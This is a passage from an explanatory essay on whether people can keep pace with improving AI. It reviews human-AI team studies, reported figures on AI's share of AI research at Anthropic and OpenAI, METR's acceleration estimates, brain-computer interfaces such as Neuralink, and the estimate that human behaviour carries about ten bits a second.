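A person whose skill stays the same goes from useful to harmful as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, someone who wrongly overrules one in twenty of its right answers still helps a good deal. Once the machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same person makes the final error rate about five times higher.

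Chess suits machines unusually well, though. It has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and every game produces a clear result. In most work, people contribute partly by deciding what counts as a good answer.

### When teams beat the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, analyzes 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI, whichever did better alone.

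The first number measures how well people perform with the machine's help, as most studies of AI at work do. The second is the one that matters for keeping pace, because it shows whether an employer who already has the machine gains anything by adding the person.

When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The checking model gives a similar result, since an able person has a higher $u$ and a lower $w$.

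The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on average when they decided between given options, such as whether a photograph was fake. They gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain was not clearly different from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. When people create something, they can leave the routine parts to the machine and do the rest themselves. In many of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both judged the whole case, and the person then made the final decision.

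Nearly all of these experiments used systems older than today's chatbots, but later medical studies found the same problem. Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

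In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical case and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots given the full case named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Users left out important details and did not always act on correct suggestions. The 95 per cent figure may overstate what a chatbot could do alone, because someone must first notice and describe a real patient's symptoms.

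These findings suggest that giving everyone the final decision is a poor way to improve on a stronger machine, but they don't rule out other ways. A team might do better if the person and the machine each handled the cases they were better at, but hardly any of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues found divided the work that way.

### How much of AI research AI does

The human contribution matters most for the singularity in AI research, because this research corresponds to the term $bH$ in the three-coefficient model. AI firms have begun to publish figures on how much of the research their systems do.

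In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

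A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), breaks the work down further. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these success rates for agents working without human help:

| Research task at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

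The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to run finished models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents seem to succeed at some tasks that take days but fail at most that take an afternoon.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they said all of the main ideas had come from people, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, had developed ideas in conversation with the coding assistant Codex, and one said Codex had contributed key insights. A researcher who thought people still had better ideas had "no confidence" that this would last.

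*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a survey in which 101 of OpenAI's research staff said what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people or 30 per cent of its computing power. If they are right, the agents are as valuable as many of their colleagues, but they did not have to choose between the agents and the whole team.

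### Twice as fast, with human help

The only detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

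Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a general capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

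If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, that guess implies that AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase and that the pace without AI would be around 1.2. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research entirely on its own. The three-coefficient model adds human and machine contributions, as if each could continue without the other. When a machine multiplies what a researcher does, the two contributions can't be separated so neatly, and losing either would greatly slow progress.

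Several findings point to a smaller change. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's own index rose by 16.4 points a year after August 2025. That is only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one input.

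Anthropic's own estimates have also changed quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that about six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 times from the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, and explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

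Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details would help competitors go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

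Staff estimates of productivity are no substitute for measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

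The laboratories' figures also measure different things. Anthropic's index measures a share of work, OpenAI's table gives success rates and METR's estimate is of speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast ($1/(1-0.26)$). A laboratory could also double its speed without AI leading any of the work, if every researcher had a good enough assistant.

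METR has compared people and machines more directly, by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six models an already highly optimised version to improve, with up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People became the cheaper choice above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

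In at least one real research problem from 2026, people still contributed something that AI could not provide for less money. However, the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and the test did not include the newest models. METR also found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next year, though it was not confident of this. People still contribute a lot to AI research, but their role is moving from doing the work towards choosing and judging it.

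### A direct line to the brain

If people can't learn fast enough, they might connect themselves to the machines. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from around the start of 2024, argues for this, which Altman called the merge. It says augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with everything AI will produce, and that devices worn outside the body, such as headbands or earphones that read brain signals, may be enough. AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals, so such a device might help people express an idea they can't yet put into words.

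Most brain-computer interfaces today carry information outwards, in four steps:

1. Electrodes on or in the brain pick up electrical activity. Those closest to the cells can detect individual neurons firing.
2. A computer removes the noise and counts the signals over short periods, often a few hundredths of a second.
3. A decoder turns the pattern into an intended action. To train it, the user imagines moving a hand or tries to say a word while the computer records what the brain does.
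4. A cursor moves or a word appears, and the user sees the result and corrects it.

Controlling a cursor through a brain-computer interface is a small case of co-evolution. The user learns which thoughts move the cursor well, and engineers retrain the decoder as the brain's signals change.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024. Its 1,024 electrodes sit on 64 flexible threads in the part of the brain that controls movement. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used it to play chess and video games. Many of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, but Neuralink improved the decoder and he regained control. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

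Neuralink measures control in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a user has to click one highlighted square among $N$, and makes $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect clicks in $T$ seconds, the rate is

$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\,(C-I)}{T}$$

On a 30-by-30 grid, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second, which would take about 49 correct clicks a minute on such a grid. Neuralink said its own engineers reached about 10 bits a second with an ordinary mouse.

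Other groups have restored speech. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who tried to speak while 256 electrodes recorded his brain activity. The computer identified his words with 97.5 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation.

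The devices are a great advance for these patients, bringing them closer to what a healthy person can already do with a mouse or a voice. But no patient has shown an ability beyond the normal human range.

Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, hopes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes placed in the brain. It would send and receive information by ultrasound, which can reach deep into tissue. This approach might cover far more of the brain than electrodes do, with less damage. The company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors, and presented a long-term research plan but no results in patients.

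### Ten bits a second

A faster connection to a machine helps only if the brain has more to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in around a billion.

Typing is one of their examples. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry $\log_2 26$, or 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the text so far can often guess the next letter, and each character adds only about one bit. The typist therefore produces

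$$\frac{120 \times 5}{60} \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Typists slow down a great deal when they copy random letters, each of which carries more information. This suggests that their fingers are not the limit. The same method gives about 13 bits a second for normal speech and just under 3 for Card's patient. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people solving Rubik's cubes and playing fast video games. They predicted that someone with a Neuralink implant would also communicate at about 10 bits a second and could do as well with a telephone.

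Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A person walking over rough ground, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without deciding to. An interface that could use this fast, unconscious control might carry much more information than typing does. That would be useful for moving a robotic arm but would not obviously help anyone think.

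The figure also depends on how much of the message an observer could have predicted. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits a second. That is three times as much as Zheng and Meister's method gives, partly because Coupé's team took less account of context. The conclusion hardly changes, since 39 bits a second is still tiny compared with what computers exchange.

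A more important objection is that bits do not measure value. At 10 bits a second, someone who works for eight hours produces 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, about the size of a small image file. Yet one sentence from a judge or a laboratory director can redirect the work of thousands of people. If people increasingly contribute goals and judgement, a slow channel may be enough to carry their instructions. Deciding what instructions to give is harder, because people also have to understand what the machines have done, and a faster interface would not necessarily help them understand it faster.

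The estimate therefore suggests that a cable alone wouldn't let people think at a machine's speed. It doesn't rule out Kurzweil's larger proposal, in which artificial neurons would do some of the thinking. Nobody has shown that such neurons can work as part of a human mind, and if they did most of the thinking, it would be hard to say that the person had kept up.

### What keeping pace would look like

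The best evidence that people were keeping pace would be human-machine teams that continued to outscore machines working alone as the machines improved. A rising team score is not enough. Suppose successive models score 50, 80 and 110 on a task. If the same people working with each model score 70, 100 and 130, they add 20 points each time. If they score 70, 90 and 110 instead, the team score still rises, but their contribution falls from 20 points to 10 and then to zero.

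Such a test would have to give both sides the same budget. The money that would pay a team's wages could go toward more computing for the competing machine, or toward a second machine to check its work. METR's expenditure horizon offers a way to make this comparison, and researchers could repeat it with every major release. They would also need problems whose answers nobody could have trained on, and independent judges who didn't know which answers came from teams.

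The choice of tasks would affect the result. Chess players and people checking a diagnosis have mostly lost their advantage over the machine alone, whereas METR's staff still design better tests than the models do. Researchers could ask a team and a machine to choose ten research projects each, fund all twenty, and compare the results three years later. By then both the models and the people would have changed, so the researchers would have to start a new round every year.
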